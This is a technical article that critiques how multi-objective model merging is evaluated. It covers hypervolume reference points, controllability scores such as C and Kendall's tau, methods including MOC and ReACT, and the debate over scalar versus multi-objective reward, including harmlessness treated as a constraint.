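APEX's hypervolume is 10.9 times that of the same generator trained with equal fixed weights when measured from the base model's performance, and a reported 3.2 times when measured from the early-training point. The first figure also uses only the final model, while the second uses ten models saved during training. Applying both reference points to the final models' published scores isolates the effect of the reference point.

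| Final model | From the base model (×10⁻⁵) | From the early-training point (×10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| APEX | 4.49 | 89 |
| trained for human preference only | 1.11 | 66 |
| trained with equal fixed weights | 0.41 | 38 |
| trained for legible text only | 0 | 19 |

The order is the same in both columns, but APEX's lead over fixed weights falls from 10.9 times to about 2.3 times. The model trained for legible text scores zero in the first column because it is slightly worse than the base model on two rewards, by 0.01 on a distortion scale that goes up to 5 and by 0.07 on an aesthetic scale that goes up to about 10. Either drop alone would make the score zero, even though legibility improved from 0.59 to 0.92. A zero is sensible if any decline from the base model is unacceptable, but it is misleading if a decline of 0.01 is too small to notice.

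A good reference point would therefore be the lowest rewards that users could accept, fixed before anyone sees the results. If those limits are unknown, evaluators can report hypervolume for several reference points and check whether the ranking changes.

### A small gap in hypervolume

Even with a reasonable reference point, the size of a difference can be hard to interpret. In the two-parameter example from earlier, the specialised models' rewards run from −8 to 0 on the first objective and from −20 to 0 on the second. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 gives the merge with coefficient λ on the first model the rewards

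(1 − (1 − λ)², 1 − λ²)

With the reference point at (0, 0), the hypervolume of all the merges together is the area under this curve:

∫₀¹ (1 − λ²) × 2(1 − λ) dλ = 5/6 ≈ 0.833

For the true Pareto front, the best attainable rewards for a user who puts a weight of m on the first objective are

r₁ = −4(1 − m)² [1 + 16/(4 − 3m)²]

r₂ = −4m² [1 + 4/(4 − 3m)²]

The area under the rescaled front is about 0.859. By this measure, the merges achieve 97 per cent of what is possible.

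Yet the losses are not trivial. At the same first reward as the equal merge, the point on the front has a raw second reward of about −4.03 instead of −5, cutting the merge's shortfall on the second objective by almost a fifth.

The gap in hypervolume is small because most of the area lies far from the front. If each point in the area represents a user's minimum requirements, both sets satisfy the many users who ask for little but not the few who ask for nearly everything. They differ only for the 2.5 per cent of requirements that lie between the two curves. Moving the reference point to (0.5, 0.5) leaves out the undemanding users and reduces the hypervolume to 0.109 for the merges and 0.128 for the front, so the merges now achieve only 86 per cent of the front's hypervolume.

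The hypervolume leaves out part of the users' loss. It depends only on which merges exist, not on who receives them. The mapping shortfall of a rewarded soup that copies the user's weights doesn't change the score of 5/6, and a system that reversed every user's weights would score the same.

### Sets of different sizes

Adding a model to a set never reduces the set's hypervolume, so a larger set can score higher even if its models are no better. The two-parameter example shows how large this effect can be. In the table below, the separately trained models are all on the true front, with preference weights spaced as before, and the 11 merges have coefficients in steps of 0.1.

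| Models on offer | Hypervolume from (0, 0) |
|---|---|
| the two specialised models | 0 |
| three separately trained models | 0.51 |
| four separately trained models | 0.65 |
| 11 merges | 0.80 |
| 11 separately trained models | 0.81 |
| every possible merge | 0.83 |
| the whole true front | 0.86 |

Eleven merges have a much higher hypervolume than three separately trained models, even though all three trained models are Pareto-optimal and only two of the merges are. When there are 11 of each, the separately trained models have a slightly higher hypervolume. Going from 11 merges to every possible merge adds about 0.037 to the hypervolume, which is more than the 0.025 gap between the full set of merges and the true front.

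Users benefit from having more models to choose from, and extra merges take almost no compute to make, so a developer deciding which service to offer may want to count the larger choice. An evaluator who wants to know whether merged models are as good as separately trained ones should compare sets of equal size. This is difficult because training each separate model takes a lot of compute. In Xie and colleagues' question-answering tests, for example, the MORLHF fronts had only two or three models, while the merged fronts had nine to eleven, and the paper marks the MORLHF hypervolumes with an asterisk.

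Li and colleagues use a different benchmark when there are few tasks to merge. They evaluate merges over a dense grid of coefficients and treat the resulting front as the true one. This fairly tests whether a search has found the best merges, but it doesn't measure how much better a model made without merging might be. In the two-parameter example, the benchmark would be 0.83 rather than 0.86. They note that with eight tasks, a brute-force search can't find even the best merges.

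### Sparsity, spacing and front length

Hypervolume gives little indication of how a set's models are distributed, so many papers add other measures. Zhong and colleagues report two. Sparsity takes the models in order along the front and averages the squared distance between neighbours:

sparsity = [1 / (n(N − 1))] Σ ‖yᵢ − yᵢ₊₁‖²

where n is the number of objectives and N is the number of models. Spacing is the standard deviation of each model's distance to its nearest neighbour, and it is zero when these distances are all equal. Lower values are supposed to be better for both, because they suggest a front without large or uneven gaps. Xie and colleagues also report front length, which despite its name is a count. It is the number of models in a set that no other model in the same set dominates.

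Sparsity and spacing can both give the worse of two sets a better score. In the following comparison, the second set doubles every reward in the first.

| Measure | (1, 4), (2, 3), (4, 1) | (2, 8), (4, 6), (8, 2) | Supposed to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 9 | 36 | high |
| Front length | 3 | 3 | high |
| Sparsity | 2.5 | 10 | low |
| Spacing | 0.67 | 1.33 | low |

Each model in the second set dominates its counterpart in the first. But the second front is twice as wide, so the same number of models is spread over twice the distance, which quadruples sparsity and doubles spacing. A system that ignored the weights and returned the same model for every user would score zero on both, the best possible value.

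Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a better front usually covers a wider range and so has greater sparsity and spacing. They consult these two measures only when results on their main measures are very close. In one of Zhong and colleagues' two-objective tests, the rewarded soup did better than Panacea on sparsity (890 against 5,333) and spacing (90 against 276), where lower is better, but worse on hypervolume (519 against 840), where higher is better. The soup's models were closer together partly because they covered a smaller range of rewards.

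Front length has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't measure how good the models are. Eleven poor models that represent 11 different trade-offs have a front length of 11, the same as 11 excellent ones. A low count is more informative, because it means the system offers some users a model that is worse than another of its models on at least one objective and better on none.

### Searching for merges by hypervolume

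Hypervolume can also guide the search for good merges. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way in a method called MOBO-Merge. The method tests a few merges, then fits a statistical model that predicts each benchmark score from the merging coefficients and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It next tests the merge predicted to add most to the hypervolume of those found so far, updates the predictions and repeats. The developer can then choose from the resulting front without ever stating preference weights.

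Agarwal and colleagues tried this on two families of language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one setting they merged a model tuned to follow instructions with one tuned for mathematics, and in another they added a third model, chosen for writing code. They compared three ways of merging:

- Linear merging is the plain weighted average, with a single coefficient for two models.
- Block-linear merging divides the layers into four groups and gives each group its own coefficients.
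- TIES discards the smallest parameter changes and resolves cases where the models' changes have opposite signs before it combines them.

Extra coefficients should help. In the two-parameter example, separate coefficients for x and y could reach the whole Pareto front.

For each combination, Agarwal and colleagues ran ten guided searches and ten random ones. The searches used 30 per cent of each benchmark's questions, and the team then measured the hypervolume of the resulting fronts on the other 70 per cent. They kept the reference point fixed within each row of the table below, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Each cell gives the average hypervolume for guided search, then for random search.

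| Models merged | Linear | TIES | Block-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, two | 0.0659 / 0.0664 | 0.0847 / 0.0739 | 0.0737 / 0.0677 |
| Qwen, three | 0.0131 / 0.0129 | 0.0184 / 0.0145 | 0.0161 / 0.0144 |
| Llama, two | 0.1036 / 0.1017 | 0.1145 / 0.0764 | 0.1057 / 0.0879 |
| Llama, three | 0.0430 / 0.0367 | 0.0429 / 0.0055 | 0.0634 / 0.0289 |

Guided search did better than random search in 11 of the 12 comparisons. It made little difference to linear merging of two models, where 100 random values of the one coefficient cover the possibilities well. It helped much more with methods that have several coefficients, and it more than doubled the hypervolume of block-linear merging for three Llama models. The guided searches tested 104 to 118 merges, while the random ones tested 100. The extra merges may account for some of the smallest gains but probably not for the large ones.

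With guided search, TIES had the highest average in three rows and block-linear merging in the fourth. Agarwal and colleagues plotted the fronts from one of the two-model Qwen searches and found that the three methods covered different regions of the trade-off between instruction following and mathematics. Block-linear merging had the largest hypervolume in that search, and TIES did not dominate even the plain linear front. All three methods found merges that beat both original models on both benchmarks. In a Llama search, no merge matched the better original on both benchmarks at once. Agarwal and colleagues concluded from these plots that a single summary number is insufficient. A developer who needs a particular balance of skills can compare the methods on the part of the front near that balance, where a method with a lower overall score may have the better model.

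## The case for testing control separately

A developer who has plotted a Pareto front can pick a point on it by eye, but the user of a finished system usually submits preference weights and receives one model without seeing the others. A good set of models is of little use to that user if the weights select the wrong one, so some researchers test controllability separately from the quality of the set.

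As earlier examples showed, hypervolume and the average weighted sum can both be high when the weights have the wrong effect or none. He and colleagues, who train a single model that takes the weights as an input, distinguish alignment from controllability. They define alignment as training a model towards one fixed preference, and controllability as the model's behaviour varying systematically with the preferences each user states. They stress that higher rewards are not always better when the aim is controllability. Someone who asks for a serious answer with a little humour hasn't asked for the funniest answer available, even if it is just as helpful.

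He and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which a simulated fisherman has 200 turns. On each turn, the fisherman either fishes or gathers wood, and succeeds half the time. Every way of dividing the turns yields about 100 items, so every division is Pareto-optimal. Agents trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards tended to collect mostly one kind of item, whereas agents trained with their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), collected wood and fish roughly in proportion to the weights.

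He and colleagues count the first result as a failure, but a user with linear preferences would disagree. With weights of 0.6 on wood and 0.4 on fish, 100 pieces of wood score 60, while 60 pieces of wood and 40 fish score 52. The disagreement is partly about what a weight of 0.6 means, but the scores also show that better control in He and colleagues' sense can reduce some users' reward.

### Counting correctly ordered pairs

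Xie and colleagues measure control with a controllability score, C. The evaluator runs the system at N settings of the weights and compares every pair of settings:

C = (pairs in which every reward is ordered as its weight is) / [N(N − 1)/2]

For example, changing the weights from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.3) should raise the first reward and lower the second. If either reward moves the wrong way, the pair doesn't count. C therefore measures rank agreement, not how far the rewards move.

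With two objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 settings and 55 pairs of settings, so a score of 0.98 means that one pair is wrong. The table converts Xie and colleagues' scores in two tests into the number of wrong pairs.

| Method | C, helpful and harmless | Wrong pairs | C, summarisation | Wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 0.84 | 9 | 1.00 | 0 |
| RiC | 0.85 | 8 | 0.82 | 10 |
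| MOD | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Bone Soup | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the first test, the rewarded soup and RiC differ by only one pair, which is too little to rank them. The gap between these two and the other methods is more convincing. Even so, C doesn't measure the size of the errors, so a reversal of 0.001 points of reward counts as much as a reversal of a whole point. Ten of the 55 pairs are also neighbours whose weights differ by only 0.1, and noise in the test could easily change their order.

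A pair can also be wrong for either of two reasons. If both rewards move the wrong way, the system has given each user the model that the other should have had, and swapping the models would fix the fault. If only one reward moves the wrong way, one model beats the other on both objectives, and swapping them would not fix it. C does not distinguish these faults, so an evaluator who wants to tell them apart also needs the front length, which falls only when one model dominates another.

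### What a perfect score leaves open

Five of the eight scores in the table are perfect, partly because the test is easy for merged models. Moving the coefficient towards a specialised model usually raises that model's own reward and lowers the other. Whenever that holds, any rule that increases λ as μ increases will put every pair in the right order.

The two-parameter example shows how little this requires. Its plain merges have C = 1, although every merge between the two ends is dominated.

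C can also miss a mapping shortfall. In the example, setting λ = μ gives users less reward than choosing the best λ for each user, but both rules have C = 1. A rule that only moves λ from 0.495 to 0.505 across the whole range of weights also has C = 1, yet it gives a user who cares only about the first objective a reward of −1.96 when a model with a reward of 0 was available.

A perfect score (C = 1) means that none of the tested models dominates another. Because the weights sum to 1, any change of setting raises at least one weight and lowers at least one other. If C = 1, the corresponding rewards rise and fall with their weights, so each model beats the other on at least one reward. A full front length does not guarantee a perfect score, because a system whose rewards always move opposite to their weights can also have one, with a C of zero.

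It is also worth asking whether an ideal system would score 1. Suppose that a model with rewards r is the best attainable for weights μ, and a model with rewards r′ is the best for weights μ′. Each scores at least as well as the other at its own weights:

Σ μᵢ(rᵢ − rᵢ′) ≥ 0 and Σ μᵢ′(rᵢ′ − rᵢ) ≥ 0

Adding the two inequalities gives

Σ (μᵢ − μᵢ′)(rᵢ − rᵢ′) ≥ 0

With two objectives, this means that when weight moves to the first objective, the first reward must gain at least as much as the second. If both models are Pareto-optimal, the first reward then can't fall and the second can't rise. So if the first reward falls and the second rises, at least one linear user did not get the best attainable model.

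Ties are still possible, though, and C counts them as errors when the weights differ. In the fishing game, gathering only wood gives the best result for every linear user with more than half the weight on wood. With nine settings from 0.1 to 0.9, a system that gave each of these users the best result would get at most 24 of 36 pairs right, for a C of 0.67.

### Three objectives

Ties cause a different problem when there are three objectives. The usual grid has 66 settings and 2,145 pairs. In 660 of these pairs, the two settings share a weight, as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) do. Under the formula as written, such a pair counts only if the reward corresponding to the shared weight is exactly the same at both settings, which almost never happens with average rewards from a language model. C can therefore hardly exceed 1,485/2,145, or about 0.69, however good the control is.

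A simple fix is to compare only the rewards whose weights differ, or to leave out the 660 pairs. These choices give different scores, so three-objective values of C are comparable only when the same code produced them. A value well above 0.69 would indicate that the code doesn't follow the formula literally.

Removing the ties still doesn't make 1 the right target. With three objectives, the inequality above limits only the sum, and a single reward may move against its weight even in an ideal system. Suppose that two models are available, with these rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness:

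| Weights | Score of model A, (10, 0, 0) | Score of model B, (0, 6, 6) | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 6.0 | 2.4 | A |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | 3.0 | 4.2 | B |

The weight on factuality falls from 0.3 to 0.2, but the factuality reward rises from 0 to 6, because the more complete model is also the more factual one. Each user gets the better model, but C counts the pair as wrong. This could happen in practice, since factuality and completeness rose together in the question-answering experiment described at the start.

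### A model trained for control

MOC is the most direct attempt to train for control. He and colleagues put the weights into the prompt, ahead of the user's question, and train the model with two aims. One is the weighted sum of the usual RLHF objectives. The other is to avoid a penalty for rewards that differ from the weights themselves:

penalty = max(0, MSE(R, μ) − 0.1)

R is the list of average rewards after normalisation, and MSE is the mean of the squared differences between R and μ. A user with weights of (0.7, 0.3) should therefore get normalised rewards close to 0.7 and 0.3. For this user, a model with rewards of (1.3, 0.8) has an MSE of 0.305 and a penalty of 0.205, while a model with rewards of (0.7, 0.3) has no penalty, even though both its rewards are lower.

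This training target reflects the idea that higher rewards are not always better. The normalisation turns an average reward into 1 and a reward two standard deviations below average into 0, so a weight of zero, taken literally, means training for output that is much worse than average on that objective. The weighted sum, by contrast, favours higher rewards. At each step, the training procedure calculates how much each of these two aims should count, looking for an update that improves both. An approximation keeps the computation close to that of ordinary RLHF, and the team could train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card.

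He and colleagues tested MOC on Llama 2, using questions from a public dataset of conversations with an assistant. They paired helpfulness with humour and, separately, with harmlessness. They tested MOC, RiC and the rewarded soup at the usual 11 settings, and MORLHF at five, with a separate model for each of the five. MOC's suggestion for getting close to a crocodile was "a really big hat" when all the weight was on humour, and a slow approach or a distraction with food when it was all on helpfulness.

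The team measured control with Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

τ = (correctly ordered pairs − wrongly ordered pairs) / [n(n − 1)/2]

It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. With 11 settings, one wrong pair gives 0.96. To rank models that have two rewards each, the team first reduced the rewards to a single number:

s = π/2 − arctan[(r₂ − z₂) / (r₁ − z₁)]

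Here z is a reference point, set to (−2, −2) in the published code, and s is the angle of the line from z to the model's rewards. The angle grows as the first reward increases relative to the second.

| Method | τ, humour and helpfulness | τ, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14.2 | 10.2 |
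| MORLHF | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Rewarded soup | 1.00 | 0.96 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| RiC | 0.78 | 0.91 | 6.7 | 9.3 |

He and colleagues conclude that MOC controls its output significantly better than all the other methods. The table supports this only in the comparison with RiC. MORLHF has the same perfect scores, though on five settings instead of 11, and the rewarded soup has one wrong pair out of 110. MOC's advantage over the rewarded soup is its hypervolume, which is more than twice as large for humour and helpfulness. Its rewards are also more spread out, with an average distance between settings of 1.44 on that pair of objectives, against 1.01 for the soup. So although MOC was designed for control, its advantage appeared mainly in measures of the set, while scores on the measure of control were already close to the maximum.

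The angle makes this ceiling easier to reach, because it ignores how far a model's rewards are from the reference point. Suppose three settings produce the following rewards, measured from that point.

| Weight on the first objective | Rewards | Angle s, in radians |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.5, 4) | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.79 |
| 1 | (4, 1.5) | 1.21 |

The angle rises at every step, so τ = 1. But the middle model is worse on both objectives than either of the others, so a user who wanted a balance would do better to choose an extreme. C is stricter, counting only the pair of extremes as correctly ordered, so C = 1/3. The leniency of τ may be one reason why the rewarded soup did better on harmlessness and helpfulness in He and colleagues' test than in Xie and colleagues', with one wrong pair instead of nine, although the two teams also trained different models.

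The better evidence for testing control separately comes from an experiment in which He and colleagues removed one training aim at a time. They used another model, Qwen2.5-7B, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives.

| Training aims | τ | Wrong pairs out of 55 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.96 | 1 | 10.9 |
| weighted sum only | 0.56 | 12 | 6.3 |
| penalty only | 0.02 | 27 | 1.9 |

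The model trained only on the weighted sum had the weights in every prompt and received rewards that depended on them, yet it put 12 pairs in the wrong order. Training on the user's own score evidently doesn't guarantee control, at least with a limited amount of training. More surprisingly, the last row shows that the penalty alone, which was supposed to supply the control, produced an order no better than chance. The two aims seem to depend on each other, and the hypervolume fell when either was missing. These are single training runs, so the exact figures may not be stable.

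He and colleagues also tested MOC and RiC on four groups of randomly chosen weights that MOC had not seen in training. MOC's τ was 1.00 every time, while RiC's ranged from 0.60 to 1.00. The scores are all multiples of 0.2, which fits five settings per group, so a score of 0.80 means that one pair out of ten was in the wrong order. MOC's lead over RiC in hypervolume was less consistent. For humour and helpfulness, it was 112 per cent on the original weights but only 2 to 21 per cent on the new ones. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it rose from 10 per cent to between 35 and 60 per cent. The new weights cover less of the front, and the reference point may also have changed, so it is much clearer that MOC leads than by how much.

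Rank agreement is a more demanding test with three objectives. He and colleagues ran MOC and RiC at 11 settings of the weights for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and calculated τ between each weight and the reward for the same objective.

| Objective | MOC | RiC |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Helpfulness | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Humour | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.33 |

Several of the 11 settings give the same weight to an objective. With the standard correction for ties, this limits τ to about 0.95 for harmlessness and helpfulness and 0.93 for humour, so ties explain only a small part of the drop from the perfect two-objective scores. Some of the rest may be legitimate movement, as in the example of models A and B. MOC still scores clearly higher than RiC, so the test does distinguish between methods here.

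### When more weight makes a task worse

Control can fail much more visibly than this. Chen and Kwok (2024), in *Pareto Merging*, proposed a way to merge models once and then serve every preference from the result. Their objectives are accuracies on different tasks, and their method adds a small correction for each task to an ordinary merged model:

θ(μ) = θ_merged + Σ μₖMₖ

Each Mₖ is a matrix of parameter changes for task k. The matrices share most of their components, so they add only about 0.5 per cent to the number of parameters in an image model of moderate size. To train them, the method draws preference weights at random, builds the corresponding model and reduces a smoothed version of its largest weighted loss. When only unlabelled images are available, the loss is the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how uncertain they are. Chen and Kwok present each resulting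 model as Pareto-optimal for its preference.

In November 2025, Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this in *From Parameter to Representation*. They merged eight image classifiers, for tasks such as recognising cars, house numbers and textures, and compared Pareto Merging with their own method, ReACT. Both methods built on AdaMerging, a merging technique that takes no preference weights. The table gives the percentage accuracy on a task when all eight tasks had equal weight, when that task had half the total weight, and when it had all of it.

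| Task | Pareto Merging: equal | Half | All | ReACT: equal | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 74.2 | 74.2 | 59.9 | 70.0 | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| House numbers | 90.2 | 92.1 | 85.4 | 90.9 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| Textures | 66.7 | 64.0 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 73.7 | 78.2 |
| Average of all eight | 84.9 | 85.5 | 82.7 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 88.6 |

With all the preference weight on the cars task, Pareto Merging reached 59.9 per cent accuracy on that task. It reached 74.2 per cent on cars with equal weights on all eight tasks, and AdaMerging, which offers no control, reached 68.1 per cent. On three of the eight tasks, Pareto Merging was less accurate when the task had all the weight than when the weights were equal. With ReACT, accuracy on each of the eight tasks rose at every step as that task's weight increased.

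Both methods averaged 84.9 per cent at equal weights, so an evaluator who tested only those weights would have found no difference between them. This is the strongest practical argument for varying the weights in a test.

Wu, Yang and colleagues also moved the weight gradually from one task to another while keeping the weights of the other six tasks at zero. ReACT produced smooth trade-off curves. With Pareto Merging, changing the weights did not produce a usable trade-off for several pairs, including scenes paired with cars and handwritten digits paired with textures. The cause isn't certain. Weights that leave out six of the eight tasks may have been rare in Pareto Merging's training, and a model can become more sure of its predictions without becoming more accurate.

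ReACT avoids that training altogether. It leaves the merged model's parameters alone and corrects its final representation, the list of numbers that the model passes to the classifier for each task. For each task t, it finds a matrix Wₜ that brings the merged model's representations close to those of the specialised model, with a preference for matrices that are nearly pure rotations. It then combines them according to the user's weights:

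W(μ) = (Σ μₜWₜAₜ)(Σ μₜAₜ)⁻¹

Aₜ reflects how strongly the merged model's representations vary on task t, so tasks with more pronounced features have more influence. The paper calls the approach closed-form because every part has an exact formula. For eight tasks, the calculation took 0.056 GPU-hours, about 1/36 of what Pareto Merging took. When one task has all the weight, W(μ) is Wₜ, which imitates that task's specialised model, so the rise in accuracy is unsurprising.

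The comparison has some limits. Wu, Yang and colleagues ran Pareto Merging themselves and calculated ReACT's corrections from the unlabelled images of the test sets. With only a tenth of those images, ReACT still averaged 86.5 per cent when one task had all the weight, compared with 82.7 for Pareto Merging. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and the paper leaves language models to future work.

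It also reports uniformity, a stricter measure of control based on how much accuracy the merged model loses on each task relative to that task's specialised model. A perfect score requires the losses to be inversely proportional to the weights. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, a 2 per cent loss on the first task should go with a 6 per cent loss on the second. In a test that concentrated on three of the eight tasks, ReACT scored 63 out of 100 and Pareto Merging scored 53.

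Unlike C and τ, uniformity accounts for the size of the differences, but like them, it does not measure quality. Losses of 20 and 60 per cent also give a perfect score. If a developer improves the first model so that it loses nothing on the first task and still loses 6 per cent on the second, its uniformity falls from 100 to about 31, although no user is worse off.

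## The case against relying on a single score

Weighted sums, hypervolume and tests of control can rank the same systems in different orders, and each can miss a fault that another reveals. Some researchers conclude that an evaluator should look at the objectives separately and be cautious about combining them. Their argument predates merged language models and comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers have long disputed whether one number can express everything that an agent (a system that chooses actions) should aim for.

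### The debate over scalar reward

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made a bold case for a single number in *Reward is enough*. They hypothesised that maximising a scalar reward, meaning one number, is enough to produce all the abilities associated with intelligence, from perception to language. They wrote that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as a taste for risk or an aversion to it. They regarded learning with several objectives as a specialised problem whose solutions usually don't generalise.

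Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that scalar reward is the special case. A scalar is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles scalars, but not the other way round. They also argued that a weighted sum limits the solutions an agent can find, and that no scalar can represent certain preferences, such as a strict order of priority. They gave the example of an animal that values food more when it is hungry, so the value of food relative to other goods keeps changing. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, later called the idea that all goals amount to maximising a reward signal one of the field's three dogmas.

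The utility-based approach is more moderate. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, start from the premise that somebody eventually picks one way of behaving, and that this choice reduces a list of values to a single utility, even if only in the person's head. They object to fixing the formula for that utility before anyone has seen the options. A transport planner may not know the future price of pollution credits, and a committee may be unable to put a number on a view that a new railway would spoil. People often find it easier to choose between real alternatives than to weigh hypothetical ones.

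In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) add that a single number makes mistakes hard to diagnose. Suppose a robot breaks a vase and its owner asks why it didn't swerve. If the robot has only a total value for each action, it can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points lower. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5 per cent. The owner can then decide whether the robot misjudged the risk or has the wrong priorities. An evaluator who sees only a total score for each language model has the same difficulty.

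### Limits and strict priorities

A weighted sum assumes that enough of one reward can always make up for a lack of another, but many users don't think this way. For example, a user might need a harmlessness reward of at least 5 and, beyond that, want as much helpfulness as possible.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Q | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
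| R | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |

The user wants Q, and equal weights also select it. But if the developer raises P's helpfulness from 9 to 14, P's score rises to 8 and exceeds Q's, even though P still fails the user's requirement. Only a weight on helpfulness between about 0.33 and 0.36 would now select Q, and if P's helpfulness rose above 15, no weights would select it. A weighted sum can have the same effect as a limit for a particular set of models, but the weights needed change whenever the models change.

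A strict priority is even harder to express. Suppose harmlessness always comes first and helpfulness only breaks ties. If both rewards can take any value in a range, no formula can combine them into one number that preserves this order. Each level of harmlessness would need a separate interval of numbers to cover the different levels of helpfulness. Each interval would contain at least one fraction that no other interval contains, which is impossible because there are more levels of harmlessness than fractions.

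This proof matters less when the choice is among a limited number of models. If an evaluator rounds harmlessness to the nearest 0.01 and helpfulness varies by at most 10 points, weighting harmlessness more than 1,000 times as heavily as helpfulness gives the same ranking as putting harmlessness strictly first. Few users would want that ranking, since a difference of 0.01 in harmlessness, which may be noise, would outweigh any gain in helpfulness. Hayes and colleagues describe planning methods that add slack to the strict priority, allowing a small loss on the main objective in return for gains on the others.

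### The worst-served objective

Other users care most about whichever objective does worst. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, express this concern as

max over θ of min over k of rₖ(θ)

where rₖ(θ) is the average reward on objective k. Their complaint about weighted sums is that they don't directly control any individual reward, so one reward can end up very low even with weights that look sensible. They illustrate the problem with an agent that repeatedly chooses between three actions.

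| Behaviour | Average rewards | Score at equal weights | Lower of the two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| always the first action | (3, 0) | 1.5 | 0 |
| always the second action | (0, 3) | 1.5 | 0 |
| always the third action | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| the first or second action at random | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At equal weights, three of the four behaviours tie, and two of those earn nothing on one objective. The random mixture is best under the max-min rule. Park and colleagues prove that the best max-min value can be found by searching for the weights that minimise the highest attainable weighted sum. Here those are equal weights, which give a value of 1.5. But an agent trained with those weights might still always choose the first action. They therefore add a small bonus for randomness, which breaks the tie. With a bonus of strength 0.1, the agent chooses each of the first two actions 49.8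 per cent of the time.

The rule can also reverse a judgement about merged models. In the two-parameter example, the best attainable model at equal weights has rewards of −3.56 and −1.64. The merge with a coefficient of about 0.39 on the first specialised model has rewards of −3.00 and −3.00. The merge has the lower weighted sum and isn't Pareto-optimal, but a user who cares only about the lower of the two rewards would still prefer it. A model with about −2.7 on both objectives would suit this user better than either of these.

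However, max-min depends even more on the units of reward than a weighted sum does, because adding a constant to one reward can change the choice. If an evaluator adds 2 to every second reward in the table, the three actions become (3, 2), (0, 5) and (1, 3), and the first action is now better than the third under max-min. Someone must therefore first decide which values of the two rewards count as equally good.

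### Averaging before or after applying a utility

The random mixture gives each objective 1.5 on average, but on any single occasion one of them gets nothing. Whether this matters depends on how the user benefits. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two orders of calculation, where u is the user's utility, r is the list of rewards from one outcome and E is the average over outcomes:

utility of the average = u(E[r])

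average utility = E[u(r)]

Researchers call the utility of the average outcome "scalarised expected returns" and the average utility of the outcomes "expected scalarised returns". Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, arriving early on some days makes up for being late on others, so the utility of the average is the right measure. If the employer fines people for each late arrival, every journey counts separately, so the average utility is the right measure. The average utility also suits medical treatment, because a patient gets one outcome rather than the average of many.

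The two calculations always give the same answer for a weighted sum, but they can differ completely for other utilities. Suppose model A earns rewards of (1, 0) on half its prompts and (0, 1) on the rest, perhaps by alternating between useful but risky answers and safe refusals, while model B always earns (0.5, 0.5). The user needs at least 0.4 on both objectives in each response, so u is 1 when a response meets this requirement and 0 otherwise.

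| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rewards | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Utility of the average | 1 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0 | 1 |

Any score calculated from average rewards, including the weighted sum, hypervolume and rank agreement, is the same for A and B. Yet this user would find every response from B acceptable and none from A. A user who needs only one of the two qualities in each response would choose A.

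This weakness is fairly easy to fix for language models. Evaluators already have the rewards for each response before they average them, so they can also report the share of responses that meet a requirement. A developer could even train on that requirement by giving a reward of 1 to each response that meets it and 0 to the others. This reward is a scalar, so Silver and colleagues are right on this point that one number can express more than a weighted sum. A rewarded soup couldn't use this reward in the same way, since each specialised model trains on only one objective, but a developer could use it to choose between merges.

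The problem is harder when an outcome takes many steps. Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on splitting utility into a sum over steps, but Hayes and colleagues explain that a non-linear utility of the total reward doesn't split this way. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes another option, applying the utility at every step and adding up the results. This suits cases in which a single moment can be dangerous. In a long conversation with a chatbot, for example, one harmful answer may matter however good the rest is.

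### Harmlessness as a weight or a limit

Harmlessness is the most important practical case. In the usual tests of merged models, a user can put all the weight on helpfulness and none on harmlessness. A rewarded soup with those weights is the model fine-tuned on the helpfulness reward alone. The weighted-sum score doesn't reflect any resulting harm, because it multiplies the harmlessness reward by zero.

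The alternative is to treat harmlessness as a constraint. As Roijers and colleagues define it, any behaviour that breaks a constraint is worse than every behaviour that meets all the constraints, however well it does on the other objectives. Safe RLHF, a training method that appeared in 2023, applies this idea to language models. It uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score the cost of harm, then solves

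maximise E[helpfulness] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

where d is the limit. During training, the procedure subtracts a multiple of the cost from the helpfulness reward. It raises the multiple while the model exceeds the limit and lowers it when the model is safely within it. Each update therefore still uses a weighted sum, but the procedure sets the weight on harm, and the user can't reduce it to zero.

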